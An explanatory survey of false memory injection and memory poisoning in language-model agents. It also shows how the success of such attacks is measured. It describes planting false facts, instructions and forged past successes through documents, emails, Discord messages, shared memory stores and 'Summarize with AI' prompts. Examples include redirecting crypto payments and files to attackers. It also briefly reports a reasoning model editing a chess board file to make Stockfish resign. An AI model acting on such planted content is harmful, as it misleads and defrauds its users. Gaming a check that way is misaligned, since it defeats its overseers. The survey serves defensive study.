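# False memory injection in networks of language-model agents, and how to measure whether the injected beliefs take hold

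## What is a false memory in a language-model agent?

A false memory in a language-model agent is text that presents something false as past experience or established fact. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a booking system. The model's context is all the text it receives when it produces its next output. An agent usually also has a memory store, which consists of notes, logs or files that outlast one conversation and from which the program later puts text back into the context. A false memory can be in the context or in the memory store.

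### Where an agent's past comes from

Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, and a conversation does not change them. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for programmers using its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the programmer's software sends the full conversation history with every request. A chat that feels continuous to the user is a series of separate calls, each with a longer transcript than the last. In a newer test feature, Anthropic's servers can hold the conversation instead, though a thread lapses five minutes after its last request and the history is still stored as text.

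Developers can also write the earlier "assistant" replies in that transcript themselves; Anthropic notes that these don't have to come from Claude. When a user asks a model what it said two minutes ago, the model can consult only the transcript. Anyone who can edit the transcript can therefore change the answer, although nobody designed this feature as an attack.

The program has to do more to carry knowledge from one conversation to the next. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts every session with an empty context. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists two kinds of file that carry knowledge between sessions, instructions written by people and notes the agent writes based on corrections and preferences. The program loads both as plain text, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a more general system, in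 which the developer's software stores a directory of files that the model can view or change through tool calls. When a developer switches the tool on, Anthropic's interface adds an instruction for the model to check the memory directory before doing anything else.

Memories can go wrong without any attacker when the program shortens a long history. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes "summarization drift", in which rare details drop out each time the program condenses older history. For example, an instruction from the first day never to call the live database directly may survive one round of condensing but be gone by the third.

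### One fact, from writing to use

Suppose a user tells a travel assistant that their company books flights through a provider called Northgate. The assistant, or a separate program that watches the conversation, writes "The user's company books through Northgate" to a memory store, where it remains after the conversation ends. Three weeks later, the user opens a new conversation and asks for a flight to Lisbon. A program searches the store for entries that resemble the request, finds the line about Northgate and pastes it into the model's context. The model then calls Northgate's booking page, although the user hasn't mentioned Northgate in this conversation.

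Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, put this cycle into two equations. Let $M$ be the memory store and $U$ the user's input, including any attached document. A writing step $W$ adds entries:

$$M' = M \cup W(U, M)$$

In a later session with a new input $U'$, a retrieval step $R$ selects entries and the model $G$ produces a response $y$:

$$y = G(U', R(U', M'))$$

The first conversation affects the second only through $R(U', M')$, the handful of retrieved lines. (The union sign simplifies matters. As Du points out, a well-designed system also merges entries, resolves contradictions between them and deletes some.)

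Now suppose the stored line names a different provider, one that an outsider runs and the company has never used. In the second conversation, the model still receives the line in the usual place and format, and nothing in the wording marks it as wrong. Provenance, a record of where a memory came from and who wrote it, would help, but Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, find no robust mechanism for tracking it in current systems. The false line can affect the answer only if the system writes it to memory, retrieves it and uses it.

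Dash and colleagues distinguish factual memory (the user prefers an aisle seat), experience memory (booking by this route worked last time) and procedural memory, which stores steps the agent can load and follow. A false experience memory is a false memory in the everyday sense, because it records an episode that never took place. Much of the research on agents deals with false factual memories.

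### Planted and socially induced memories

A planted memory is a false memory that an outsider gets into the memory store or the conversation history. The outsider needs no access to the store. In the attack that Pulipaka and colleagues study, the adversary controls only a document, web page or code repository that the user asks the assistant to read, and the assistant itself saves the invented memory about its user.

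A socially induced memory is one that the agent wrote itself after other agents misled it. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests for this case. The agent first answers a question alone, for a baseline. It then joins a discussion in which other agents argue for a particular wrong answer. In the more elaborate version, these agents have assigned roles: one states the error, another supplies invented details, a third claims that everyone agrees, a fourth poses as an expert, and a fifth voices doubt and then agrees. For the long-term test, the conclusions of the discussion go into a short summary, and the agent answers the question again in a new conversation with only that summary as background.

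Planted and socially induced memories need separate tests because an agent can fail one and pass the other. To plant a memory, an attacker only has to get a line stored, and the agent may never have considered whether it is true. A socially induced memory requires the agent to give way to an argument, so the experimenter must know what it answered beforehand. Otherwise, ignorance would count as a false memory. Xu and colleagues therefore take the questions an agent answered correctly alone and measure the share it gets wrong after the discussion. A defence may also work against only one kind of memory. For example, a provenance record might expose a note whose text came from an unfamiliar web page, but it would correctly list a socially induced memory as the agent's own work.

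The line between planting a memory and persuading an agent is not perfectly sharp. In one attack that Dash and colleagues classify, a web page presents an invented fact as ordinary knowledge. The page doesn't ask the agent to save the fact, but the agent judges it worth keeping. Under the definitions here, that memory is planted because an outsider caused it, though the mechanism looks much like persuasion.

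### Instructions, documents and retraining

People easily confuse false memory with prompt injection, the better-known attack on agents. An injected prompt is an instruction, whereas a false memory is a claim about the past or the world. Unit 42, a security research group, defines indirect prompt injection as embedding malicious instructions in an email, web page or document that the model later processes. Prompt injection works only when its text is in the context, while a poisoned memory, Dash and colleagues note, needs one successful write. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that a planted fact may come back weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with.

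In practice, injected instructions and false memories overlap. Attackers commonly use an injected instruction to get a false memory written, and a false claim can have the same effect as an instruction. For example, an agent that finds a note saying its user always wants exported files sent to a certain address will probably send them there. Security researchers mostly use the term "memory poisoning", which covers stored instructions as well as false claims. It also covers changes to existing memories. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) includes overwriting a correct memory, making a misleading one more prominent, and making a corrupted one appear to come from a trusted source.

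Poisoned reference documents are more similar to false memories. Many systems search a collection of documents and paste the relevant passages into the context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, and an attacker can add a false article to the collection. Agent memory works in nearly the same way but holds different contents. Du contrasts its records of interactions (tool logs, user corrections, partial plans) with the encyclopedia articles that a reference collection might hold. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), another survey, also treats the two as related but separate. The difference matters for belief because the agent can doubt an article's outside author, whereas a note in its own store reads as its own earlier conclusion. This difference disappears once the agent reads the false article and takes a note.

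Injecting a false memory is different from retraining a model on false facts. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports an existing division of memory by form, in which token-level memory consists of text and parametric memory lies in the weights. A developer who trains a falsehood into the weights changes the model in every conversation, and can't remove the falsehood afterwards by deleting a line of text. A false memory, as meant here, doesn't change the weights, so the falsehood is gone when the same model is given a clean memory store.

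### What a network of agents adds

An agent working alone reads input from its user, its tools and its own notes. In a network, it also reads what other agents write, including messages, edits to files it will read, and pages it may find by searching. Some of this sharing is routine. Teams that use Claude Code, for example, keep common instruction files under version control, so every member's agent loads the same text.

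Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, built a small model of such a network. Each agent has a private memory, receives messages from its neighbours and can search a shared simulated web. Some agents are fabricators, instructed to promote a false claim. The rest are honest agents, which have no such instruction but may still be wrong. In every round, each agent searches the web, states its position on the claim and saves to its memory a summary of what it has seen and concluded. An honest agent that accepts the claim then publishes an article supporting it, which other agents can find in the next round, so articles by deceived agents accumulate on the web.

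Checking agents one at a time can miss false beliefs. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that they can arise even when each model, search tool and memory looks harmless in isolation. People have already caused something similar outside the laboratory. Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation into paid services that filled the web with promotional articles for a smart wristband that does not exist; several AI assistants then recommended it as a top choice.

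### The human research behind the vocabulary

The words "false memory" and "implanting" come from psychology. In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people four short stories from their childhood and told them that a relative had supplied them all. Three were true, but the fourth, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall at about the age of five, was invented. About a quarter of participants had adopted the invented story after a written booklet and two interviews (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025, *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’*). *Lost in the mall again* (Murphy, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) repeated the study and classed 35% of participants as having a false memory. Two critics reanalysed the data from the repeat study and put the figure at 4%, a conclusion that *Still Lost in the Mall* disputes. Much of the gap arises because the two sides define a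 memory differently.

Psychologists also separate remembering an event from believing that it happened. *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Jean Piaget, who vividly remembered nearly being kidnapped as a child long after learning that his nanny had made the story up. The distinction only partly applies to agents. An agent can reject a false line in its context, but whether a model has beliefs at all is a separate question.

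Of the factors studied in human false memory, researchers on agents have borrowed plausibility most directly. Pezdek, Finger and Hodge (1997), in *Planting False Childhood Memories*, read true and false childhood events to 29 Catholic and 22 Jewish high school students. One false event described a Catholic ritual, the other a Jewish one. Seven Catholics and no Jews remembered only the Catholic event; three Jews and one Catholic remembered only the Jewish event. In a second experiment, 20 people each tried to plant two false stories in a younger sibling or other close relative, one about being lost in a mall and one about receiving an enema. The mall story took hold in three relatives and the enema story in none. These numbers are tiny, but a newer experiment reported by PsyPost found a similar pattern. When researchers suggested that an event had happened once, up to 52% of participants formed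 a false belief if the event was highly plausible, against 10% if it was not. Yu and colleagues grade their invented claims on four levels, from highly plausible to impossible.

The Mandela effect, a false memory that many people share, is named after the widespread false recollection that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. Prasad and Bainbridge (2022), in *The Visual Mandela Effect as Evidence for Shared and Specific False Memories*, tested it by showing participants three versions of a familiar logo or character and asking them to pick the real one. For seven of 40 images, participants chose one particular wrong version more often than the right one, such as the Monopoly man with a monocle. Transparent Replications' *Report #8* found a statistical error in the original analysis, which made the result for one image no longer significant, and then reproduced all seven results with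 389 new participants. The term is an odd choice for describing social influence, because nobody in the original experiment persuaded participants to accept the wrong version, and people made the same mistakes when they drew the images from memory. In the agent studies, a group argues for the error, which is closer to Loftus's method.

Choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has switched their choice, is a closer parallel to an edited transcript. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, experimenters altered participants' answers about an event they had witnessed. Some participants accepted the altered answers as their own, justified them, and later remembered the event as those answers described it.

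The analogy fails because human and agent memories are stored differently. Drouin and colleagues explain that a person rebuilds a memory at each recall and may change it in the process. No one can inspect the original, so researchers have to trust a relative's word that the child was never lost. An agent's memory is stored as text that stays the same until a program rewrites it. One command in Anthropic's memory tool replaces "Favorite color: blue" with "Favorite color: green" and leaves the rest of the file unchanged. An experimenter can therefore run the same agent on the same task with and without a single false line, which no psychologist can do with a person.

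Whoever runs an agent's memory store can see exactly what it contains, but users often see less. For example, OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory summary does not necessarily include every detail the system can draw on.

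## How are false memories put into an agent's context?

An attacker with access to an agent's memory store can write a false memory there directly. Most attackers lack that access, so they get the agent to write it by leaving text where the agent will read it, sending the agent ordinary queries, or changing something that several agents share. Researchers who tested these channels report success rates from 0% to nearly 100%. Much of the variation comes from how they defined success.

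### Written, retrieved, used

Most researchers report separate success rates for writing, retrieving and using a false memory. Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, with 3,240 test cases. In each case, an agent carries out a task that involves an email, file, web page or other outside material, and the material contains text meant to corrupt the agent's memory. Let $N$ be the number of cases, $N'$ the number in which the planted content (or a paraphrase of it) reaches the memory store, and $K$ the number of those in which the agent's response to a related request in a new session reflects that content. The two rates are then:

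$$\text{ASR} = \frac{N'}{N}, \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{K}{N'}$$

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that succeed in writing a false memory, whether or not it later affects the agent. The retrieval success rate (RSR) is the share of those successful writes that later influence the agent's behaviour. ASR multiplied by RSR is therefore the share of all attempts that change the agent's later behaviour. Dash and colleagues ran two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, on a single model, GPT-OSS-120B, and found an average ASR of 50.46% and an average RSR of 41.05%.

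In one of the six kinds of attack in MPBench, the write to memory depends on a later reply from the user. OpenClaw stored the planted content in 67.89% of cases and HERMES in 76.00%. When the content was present, OpenClaw acted on it in 13.79% of cases and HERMES in 92.76%. Multiplying these rates gives an overall rate of about 9% for OpenClaw and 71% for HERMES, a difference that checking only the memory stores would miss. The difference comes from retrieval, because HERMES copies its stored memories into the model's standing instructions at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw looks in its memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

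Multiplying the two overall averages gives about 21%, which hides a large difference between the agents. Working through the attacks one kind at a time gives roughly 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

Most of the attacks in MPBench plant an instruction or a procedure. The closest to a false memory, in the sense used here, is a plain false statement with no request to save it. OpenClaw stored 8.33% of these statements and acted on 5.93% of the ones it stored, or about one attempt in 200. HERMES stored 64.50% and acted on 42.12% of those, or about one attempt in four. However, the benchmark gives the agents the text of emails, Slack messages and web pages directly and labels it as untrusted, which may make them more cautious than in normal use.

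The stages of an attack interfere with one another, so an attacker can't simply improve each in turn. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, ran four published attacks on four memory systems. Adjusting the attack text to make later queries retrieve it lowered the writing rate from 59.4% to 47.3%. Memory systems also rewrite what they store, which lowered the retrieval rate from 93.1% to 77.9%. An experimenter who places a false memory directly in the store will therefore tend to overestimate how often a system would retrieve one it had written itself.

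### Direct changes to the store

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that bots built with it manage more than $25 million. The framework stores conversation history from all users and apps in one external database and feeds that history back into the context.

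In one test, the researchers added an entry directly to the database that redirected future payments. A user then asked the agent to send tokens to a particular address on a test network, and the agent sent them to the attacker's address instead. An attacker would need write access to the database to do this, through badly set permissions, a compromised system or an insider. Patlan and colleagues think this is harder than other attacks but feasible, because many ElizaOS bots keep their data in online storage.

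Their second test needed no access to the database. The attacker sent the agent a message on Discord, a chat platform, that contained an invented conversation followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only the question but stored the whole message. When someone later asked it on X for a transfer, it sent the money (again, test currency) to the attacker. Both tests show the attack can work, but neither measured how often it succeeds.

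Patlan and colleagues measured success rates with CrAIBench, a benchmark they built with more than 150 cryptocurrency tasks and more than 500 attack cases. It skips the first two stages. The test program puts the false memory into the prompt and introduces it as a summary of earlier plans, so the results measure only whether agents use the memory. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. For comparison, they also placed the same core text in ordinary tool results, with the most persuasive framing known from earlier work. Claude Sonnet 3.7 resisted that version almost completely, but false memories with only a neutral introduction succeeded 55.1% of the time against the most advanced reasoning model in the test.

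Asking the user to confirm each payment didn't help much. In *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, an article for Princeton's AI Lab, d'Oleire Uquillas explains that the agent did ask for permission, but it had already filled in the attacker's address.

### Text that the agent reads and saves

Pulipaka and colleagues call their document-based attack sleeper memory poisoning. They made 700 test cases by pairing false memories with documents from 15 kinds of source, including news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 cases the false memory was about the user's preferences and beliefs or the assistant's manner in conversation, and in the other 200 it was about actions, such as where to send files. A memory write counted as successful only if the saved memory kept the attacker's intended meaning.

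The table gives results for models that save their own memories. "Used" is the share of later sessions in which a retrieved false memory affected the response to a related request.

| Model | Conversation: written | Conversation: used | Actions: written | Actions: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% |
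| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 85% | 88.5% | 80% |

A model that rarely saves false memories won't necessarily ignore those already in its context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved false memories about actions, but it acted on them more often than not once they were in its context. GPT-5.4 saved almost everything, then ignored more than half of the conversational memories.

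The memory system retrieved the false memory for 90–98% of requests on related topics and 3–18% of requests on unrelated topics. When Pulipaka and colleagues combined the three stages, the attack succeeded for related requests in 41.0–73.9% of conversational cases and 3.0–66.0% of action cases, depending on the model. For unrelated requests, it never succeeded in more than 5% of cases. Multiplying GPT-5.4's separate stage rates for actions gives about 79%, which is higher than any of these combined rates, so stage rates from separate tests give only a rough estimate of the attack's overall success.

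How often models save false memories also depends on the attack and the surrounding software. The table shows results for attack text that an automated search had tuned. A simpler attack, a fake user review, got GPT-5.5 to save its conversational memory in 4.2% of cases and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 79.0%. GPT-5.5 also saved fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude's or Gemini's software. The tuned attack worked less often with every model when a separate program did the saving.

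GhostWriter is a similar attack on office assistants that handle email and calendars. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested it on five memory agents, running each on four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each agent began with memories of a simulated five-day working week. The attacker then sent an email or calendar invitation containing a false claim, such as a new address for a colleague. If the agent saved the claim and was later asked to write to that colleague, it could send the message to the attacker.

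The agents stored the false content about 98% of the time, which is unsurprising because agents of this kind tend to save every interaction. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform incoming text before saving it, fell below 100%. The "activation rate", or how often the agent then acted on the memory, averaged about 60%. ExpeL had the lowest activation rates, 28–63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues think this is because ExpeL treats its memories as earlier examples, while the other agents treat theirs as facts.

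The attack's overall success rate depends on which cases the 60% activation rate covers. Torres and colleagues describe it as the rate "after retrieval" but give no formula. If it covers every attempt, the overall rate is 60%. If it covers only the attempts where writing succeeded, which was 98% of them, the overall rate is 59%. If it covers only retrieved memories, the overall rate is lower. Retrieval averaged about 94% with the GPT and DeepSeek models, which would give about 55%, and it was lower for some agents on the other two models. These estimates are close because nearly every attack passed the first stages.

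The choice of memory system can matter as much as the choice of model. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, compared five systems by adding one malicious instruction to a tool result in an agent's first session and then letting the agent work through a series of ordinary tasks. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna with an attack text that the researchers had not tuned:

| Memory system | Written (share of runs) | Retrieved (share of later tasks) | Acted on (share of later tasks) | Acted on at least once (share of runs) |
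|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

The second column is also a "retrieval success rate", but it differs from the RSR in MPBench. A retrieval counts here if any recognisable part of the planted text reaches the context, whether or not the agent acts on it, and the denominator includes runs where writing failed.

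Four of the systems stored the text almost every time, but what happened next differed widely among them. In one run, Graphiti stored the instruction word for word, but its search returned a list of extracted facts that omitted it. For Letta, the last two columns are almost equal, which suggests that once the instruction took hold in a run, it affected most of that run's tasks. Tuning the attack text to each memory system raised the share of later tasks affected to 46.3% for Letta and 44.0% for A-MEM.

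### Ordinary queries

Some agents keep one memory bank for all their users, so an attacker may need only a user account to plant false memories. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack, MINJA, in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. The attacker can send queries and read the answers but can't edit the memory directly or interfere with other users' queries. The agents store each query with the reasoning that followed it, and later retrieve similar records as examples to imitate.

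The attacker wants the agent to substitute one thing for another, such as using patient B's records to answer questions about patient A. The attacker's queries lead the agent to make this substitution in its own reasoning, which it then saves to memory. When another user asks about patient A, the agent retrieves the saved reasoning and may repeat the mistake.

Dong and colleagues tested agents for medical records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the false reasoning, and the agents later gave the substituted answer to 76.8% of the victims' queries. The second rate ranged from 57.0% for attacks that swapped one patient for another to 98.9% for the shopping agent on GPT-4o. The researchers measured it after the attacker had sent every query, including any that failed, so multiplying it by the first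 rate would count those failures twice.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) say in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that these figures came from idealised conditions. Dong and colleagues had started their agents with empty or nearly empty memories. Sunil and colleagues repeated the attack on a health-records agent, first with an empty memory and then with six legitimate records already in it, two of which concerned the targeted patient. With those records present, the attack's success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to 0% with Llama 3.1 8B. In the Llama test with existing records, the agent accepted the false records 99.95% of the time but never used the wrong patient's data.

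Dong and colleagues had tested fuller memories. They mixed the attack with up to 100 legitimate queries, and success at swapping patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. Success at swapping medications and shopping items stayed above 80%. But none of their legitimate queries mentioned the targeted patient or product, whereas two of the six records in the later study did. The agent can retrieve correct records about the same patient instead of the false ones, and the correct records also show it how to answer correctly. A new patient with no records would not have this protection.

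The later study is also small. It covers one pair of patients and two weaker models, and the attacker sent two queries before the test, compared with 15 in Dong and colleagues' study. The agent compared queries letter by letter, while the original agents mostly compared them by meaning. The later study therefore shows that MINJA can fail under plausible conditions, but not how often it would fail in a real hospital.

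Yang and colleagues tested crowded memories on a larger scale by loading each of five memory systems with about 50 earlier conversations before placing attack text in a tool result. Most systems still stored the malicious instruction, but the share of later tasks it affected fell in all five, to between 0% for Letta and 5.3% for Memora. Even so, the instruction affected at least one later task in 45% of the Memora runs, which would matter more than the 5.3% to an attacker who needs to divert only one payment.

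### Invented successes and invented reasoning

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) plant false memories of past experience. The attacker controls an ordinary-looking file, such as a software project's README file, that contains records of successes that never happened. The agent saves these records as experience. When it later gets a similar task, it retrieves them and imitates the procedure they describe. The user's request doesn't need to contain a trigger word or phrase, and the effect lasts until someone deletes the records.

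MPBench includes a comparable attack, in which OpenClaw stored the invented precedent in 31.67% of cases and followed it in 11.72% of those. HERMES stored it in 73.33% of cases and followed it in 35.45% of those. Both agents stored invented precedents more often than plain false statements. HERMES can also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, and when an attacker slipped an extra step into the task, HERMES saved that step in 58.33% of cases. Dash and colleagues warn that such a procedure can become more entrenched with use, because HERMES treats each run without an error as evidence that the steps are sound.

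A forged record can also contain reasoning. A record that reads "we checked this and concluded X" gives the agent both a conclusion and an apparent justification, though nothing was checked. MINJA's records are partly of this kind, since the agent copies both the wrong answer and the steps that lead to the wrong patient. But the agent produced that reasoning itself, at the attacker's prompting, whereas the reasoning in a fully forged record is invented.

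### Memory and files shared between agents

When several agents share a memory, an attacker only has to corrupt it once. ElizaOS worked this way in the Discord test, where a message on one platform changed what the agent did on another. Patlan and colleagues point out that a compromised agent could also overwrite the memory of other agents with access to the same store. They compare this to a reasoning model that beat the chess program Stockfish by editing the file that held the board position, which made Stockfish resign.

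*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared three routes into memory across ten agents: user input, tool results, and other agents. Text from tools and other agents corrupted the agents' behaviour consistently more often than text from the user. Memory stores that kept incoming text in intact blocks were the most vulnerable. Summarising the text weakened the false content somewhat, and stores that broke text into separate facts were less vulnerable. Some attacks used several records that each looked plausible alone and did harm only when the agent retrieved them together. Checking entries one by one could easily miss such attacks.

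There is less evidence on shared files than on the other channels. Dash and colleagues, for example, left memory stores with several users out of their study. Agents can also mislead each other through conversation alone.

### Attacks on deployed products

Several commercial assistants can be made to save false memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tried some of their attacks by hand on the ordinary web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi-K2.6 saved it in 22 of 25. The researchers had picked these attacks from ones that had already succeeded, so the results show that the problem exists outside the laboratory but don't estimate how often a new attack would work. The results also cover only whether the assistant saved the memory, not whether it later used it. Dash and colleagues list earlier cases,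 including one that Johann Rehberger reported on Google's Gemini and one that Unit 42 reported on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents.

Outside research, the best-documented attempts come from marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Many were built into "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trustworthy source. The companies worked in fields including finance, health and law, and one was a security vendor. Makers of free tools for creating these buttons advertise the tools as a way to improve a site's visibility in AI answers.

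Unlike a poisoned document, text sent through this channel arrives as if the user had typed it, so it could fool even an assistant that carefully separates its user's requests from outside material.

Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how many assistants saved the recommendation or changed their advice because of it. It reports that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

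Microsoft calls the practice widespread, while David Kasabji of Conscia told IT Pro that attackers are not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most demonstrations come from security researchers. The two assessments are compatible because every case Microsoft found involved a legitimate business promoting itself, and none involved hackers or scammers.

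## What counts as a successful manipulation?

Researchers who study false memory use "success" for anything from a line in a file to a claim the agent defends in argument. From weakest to strongest, the outcomes are:

1. The memory store contains the false text.
2. A program retrieves the text and puts it into the agent's context.
3. The agent states the claim as true.
4. The agent acts on the claim.
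5. The agent passes the claim on, to other agents or into new memories.
6. The agent keeps the claim after its source is gone.
7. The agent keeps the claim when someone challenges it.

The ranking is rough because an agent can act on a claim it has never stated. Evidence of one outcome also doesn't show that the next one in the ranking occurred.

### Gaps between the outcomes

Studies use "attack success rate" to mean different things. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful if the injected text is stored, while the end-to-end rate in *MemSecBench* (2026) also requires the agent to recall the text, adopt it and act on it. *MemSecBench* also reports a repair rate, where a repair counts only if it removes the false memory and leaves the useful ones intact.

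An injected memory may lose its harmful part before it is retrieved. Zang and colleagues give the example of a web page that passes off an attacker's server as the official download site for a software package. A memory system that condenses the page might keep a note about installing the package but drop the server's address. A later search would find the note, and a researcher could record a successful retrieval even though the harmful address was gone.

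Even an intact memory often has no effect. Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems. In four of them, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in just under a quarter of the later tasks for which the system had retrieved the planted text. In the fifth, Mem0, it did so in 14%. Tuning the attack text to the Letta system raised retrieval only from 65% to 72% of later tasks, but it raised the share of those retrievals that led to the attacker's action from 24% to 64%, so measuring only retrieval would have missed most of the change.

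Yang and colleagues also checked whether planted text spread within the memory store, for example because the agent acted on it and then saved a record of doing so. Before tuning, 60–82% of the tasks in which the agent retrieved planted text involved only the original entries, depending on the system. The rest involved new or rewritten entries.

An agent's willingness to pass on a claim is harder to measure when the experiment requires the agent to do so. In the main experiments of Yu and colleagues, honest agents that accept the claim always publish an article supporting it, so the articles can't show that an agent would choose to spread it.

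"After its source is gone" can mean that the author has stopped or that the text has disappeared. Yu and colleagues withdrew the fabricator but left its articles and the other agents' notes in place, and acceptance barely changed. This shows that agents can keep accepting a claim after the campaign ends, but not that they would do so if the text were removed. Persistence after the campaign also doesn't mean that the claim will withstand a challenge. When every honest agent received a single fact-check notice after the withdrawal, acceptance was 27.8%, compared with 84.4% without the notice.

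### Compared with what?

An injection has succeeded only if the agent says or does something that it would not have said or done otherwise. Let $Y_1$ be 1 if an agent with the false memory produces the outcome and 0 if it doesn't, and let $Y_0$ be the same for that agent without the false memory. The effect of the injection is then:

$$P(Y_1 = 1) - P(Y_0 = 1)$$

Suppose a travel assistant recommends a certain airline in 40 of 100 conversations, and in 55 of 100 after someone plants a note praising it. The injection raises the rate by 15 percentage points, but a researcher who looked only at the second set of conversations would report a 55% success rate.

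Some researchers judge success separately for each task. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), the agent performs each task twice with the same random seed, once with an empty memory store and once after the attack. The attack counts as successful only if the agent acts safely the first time and takes the attacker's action the second time.

This rule removes cases where the agent would have misbehaved anyway, but it ignores changes in the opposite direction. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) asked language models to judge 80 false claims about invented people, first with one news report and then with three identical ones. With the extra copies, Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to accepting 22 claims and stopped accepting 12 others. Counting only the 22 new acceptances gives a success rate of 27.5%, but the net change is 12.5 points, which is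 not statistically significant. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this, because the same random draws can lead to different answers when the contexts differ.

A control agent with harmless memories in the same format as the false one is better than a control agent with an empty store, which differs from the poisoned agent in having no memories at all. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports a control with harmless memories, in which the agent sent nothing to an outside recipient in any of 288 trials. The messages sent in the attacked runs can therefore be attributed to the poison.

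Researchers can get different attack success rates from the same pairs of runs by dividing by different totals. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) counts the pairs in which the agent completes a task normally but fails it under attack. It divides this count by all pairs on the AgentDojo benchmark, but only by the pairs in which the normal run succeeded on τ³-bench. If an agent normally completes 60 of 100 tasks and an attack makes it fail 30 of those 60, the first method gives 30% and the second gives 50%.

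Yu and colleagues used a simpler baseline, asking each model about each claim once, without messages, sources or memory. The models accepted between 0% and 9.1% of the claims. Agents in the network answer ten times, which might change their answers even without a fabricator. One variation suggests this effect is small. Qwen3-8B agents that could consult only their own notes accepted 6.6% of claims after ten rounds. The same model accepted 4.1% when asked once and 84.4% in the full network. A closer control would let honest agents discuss the claim and search the clean web with no fabricator present.

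### Success without belief

An attacker often doesn't need the agent to believe anything. When an agent follows a false note about where its user wants exported files sent, it only copies an address. The note doesn't have to change an earlier belief, because the agent had none about where the files should go. Pulipaka and colleagues found that false memories worked best when they resembled useful background of this kind, such as a preference or a workflow rule, because the agent could use them while appearing to do what the user asked.

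Whether the copied address counts as a belief depends on the definition. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* treats a belief as a commitment that a system stores, updates, consults and allows to influence its actions, and does not claim that language models believe things as people do. The address is a belief under this definition, which suits an engineer who needs to find the entry that caused a wrong upload. The definition is less useful for finding out whether an attack changed anything beyond the stored text, because it counts every stored line that guides an action as a belief.

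### Do deceived agents give bad advice?

Yu and colleagues tested whether false claims from a discussion carried over into agents' advice. Each claim placed an invented thing in a larger group, such as a new member named Sohwa in the South Korean pop group IVE. After the discussion, the researchers asked each honest agent for three recommendations from the larger group (three IVE members to follow, in this example) and checked whether the invented name was among them. The agents answered once from what they had already seen and once after searching the simulated web again.

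| Model | Named the invented entity: earlier information only | Named the invented entity: after a new search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.2% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.8% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8% | 31.2% |
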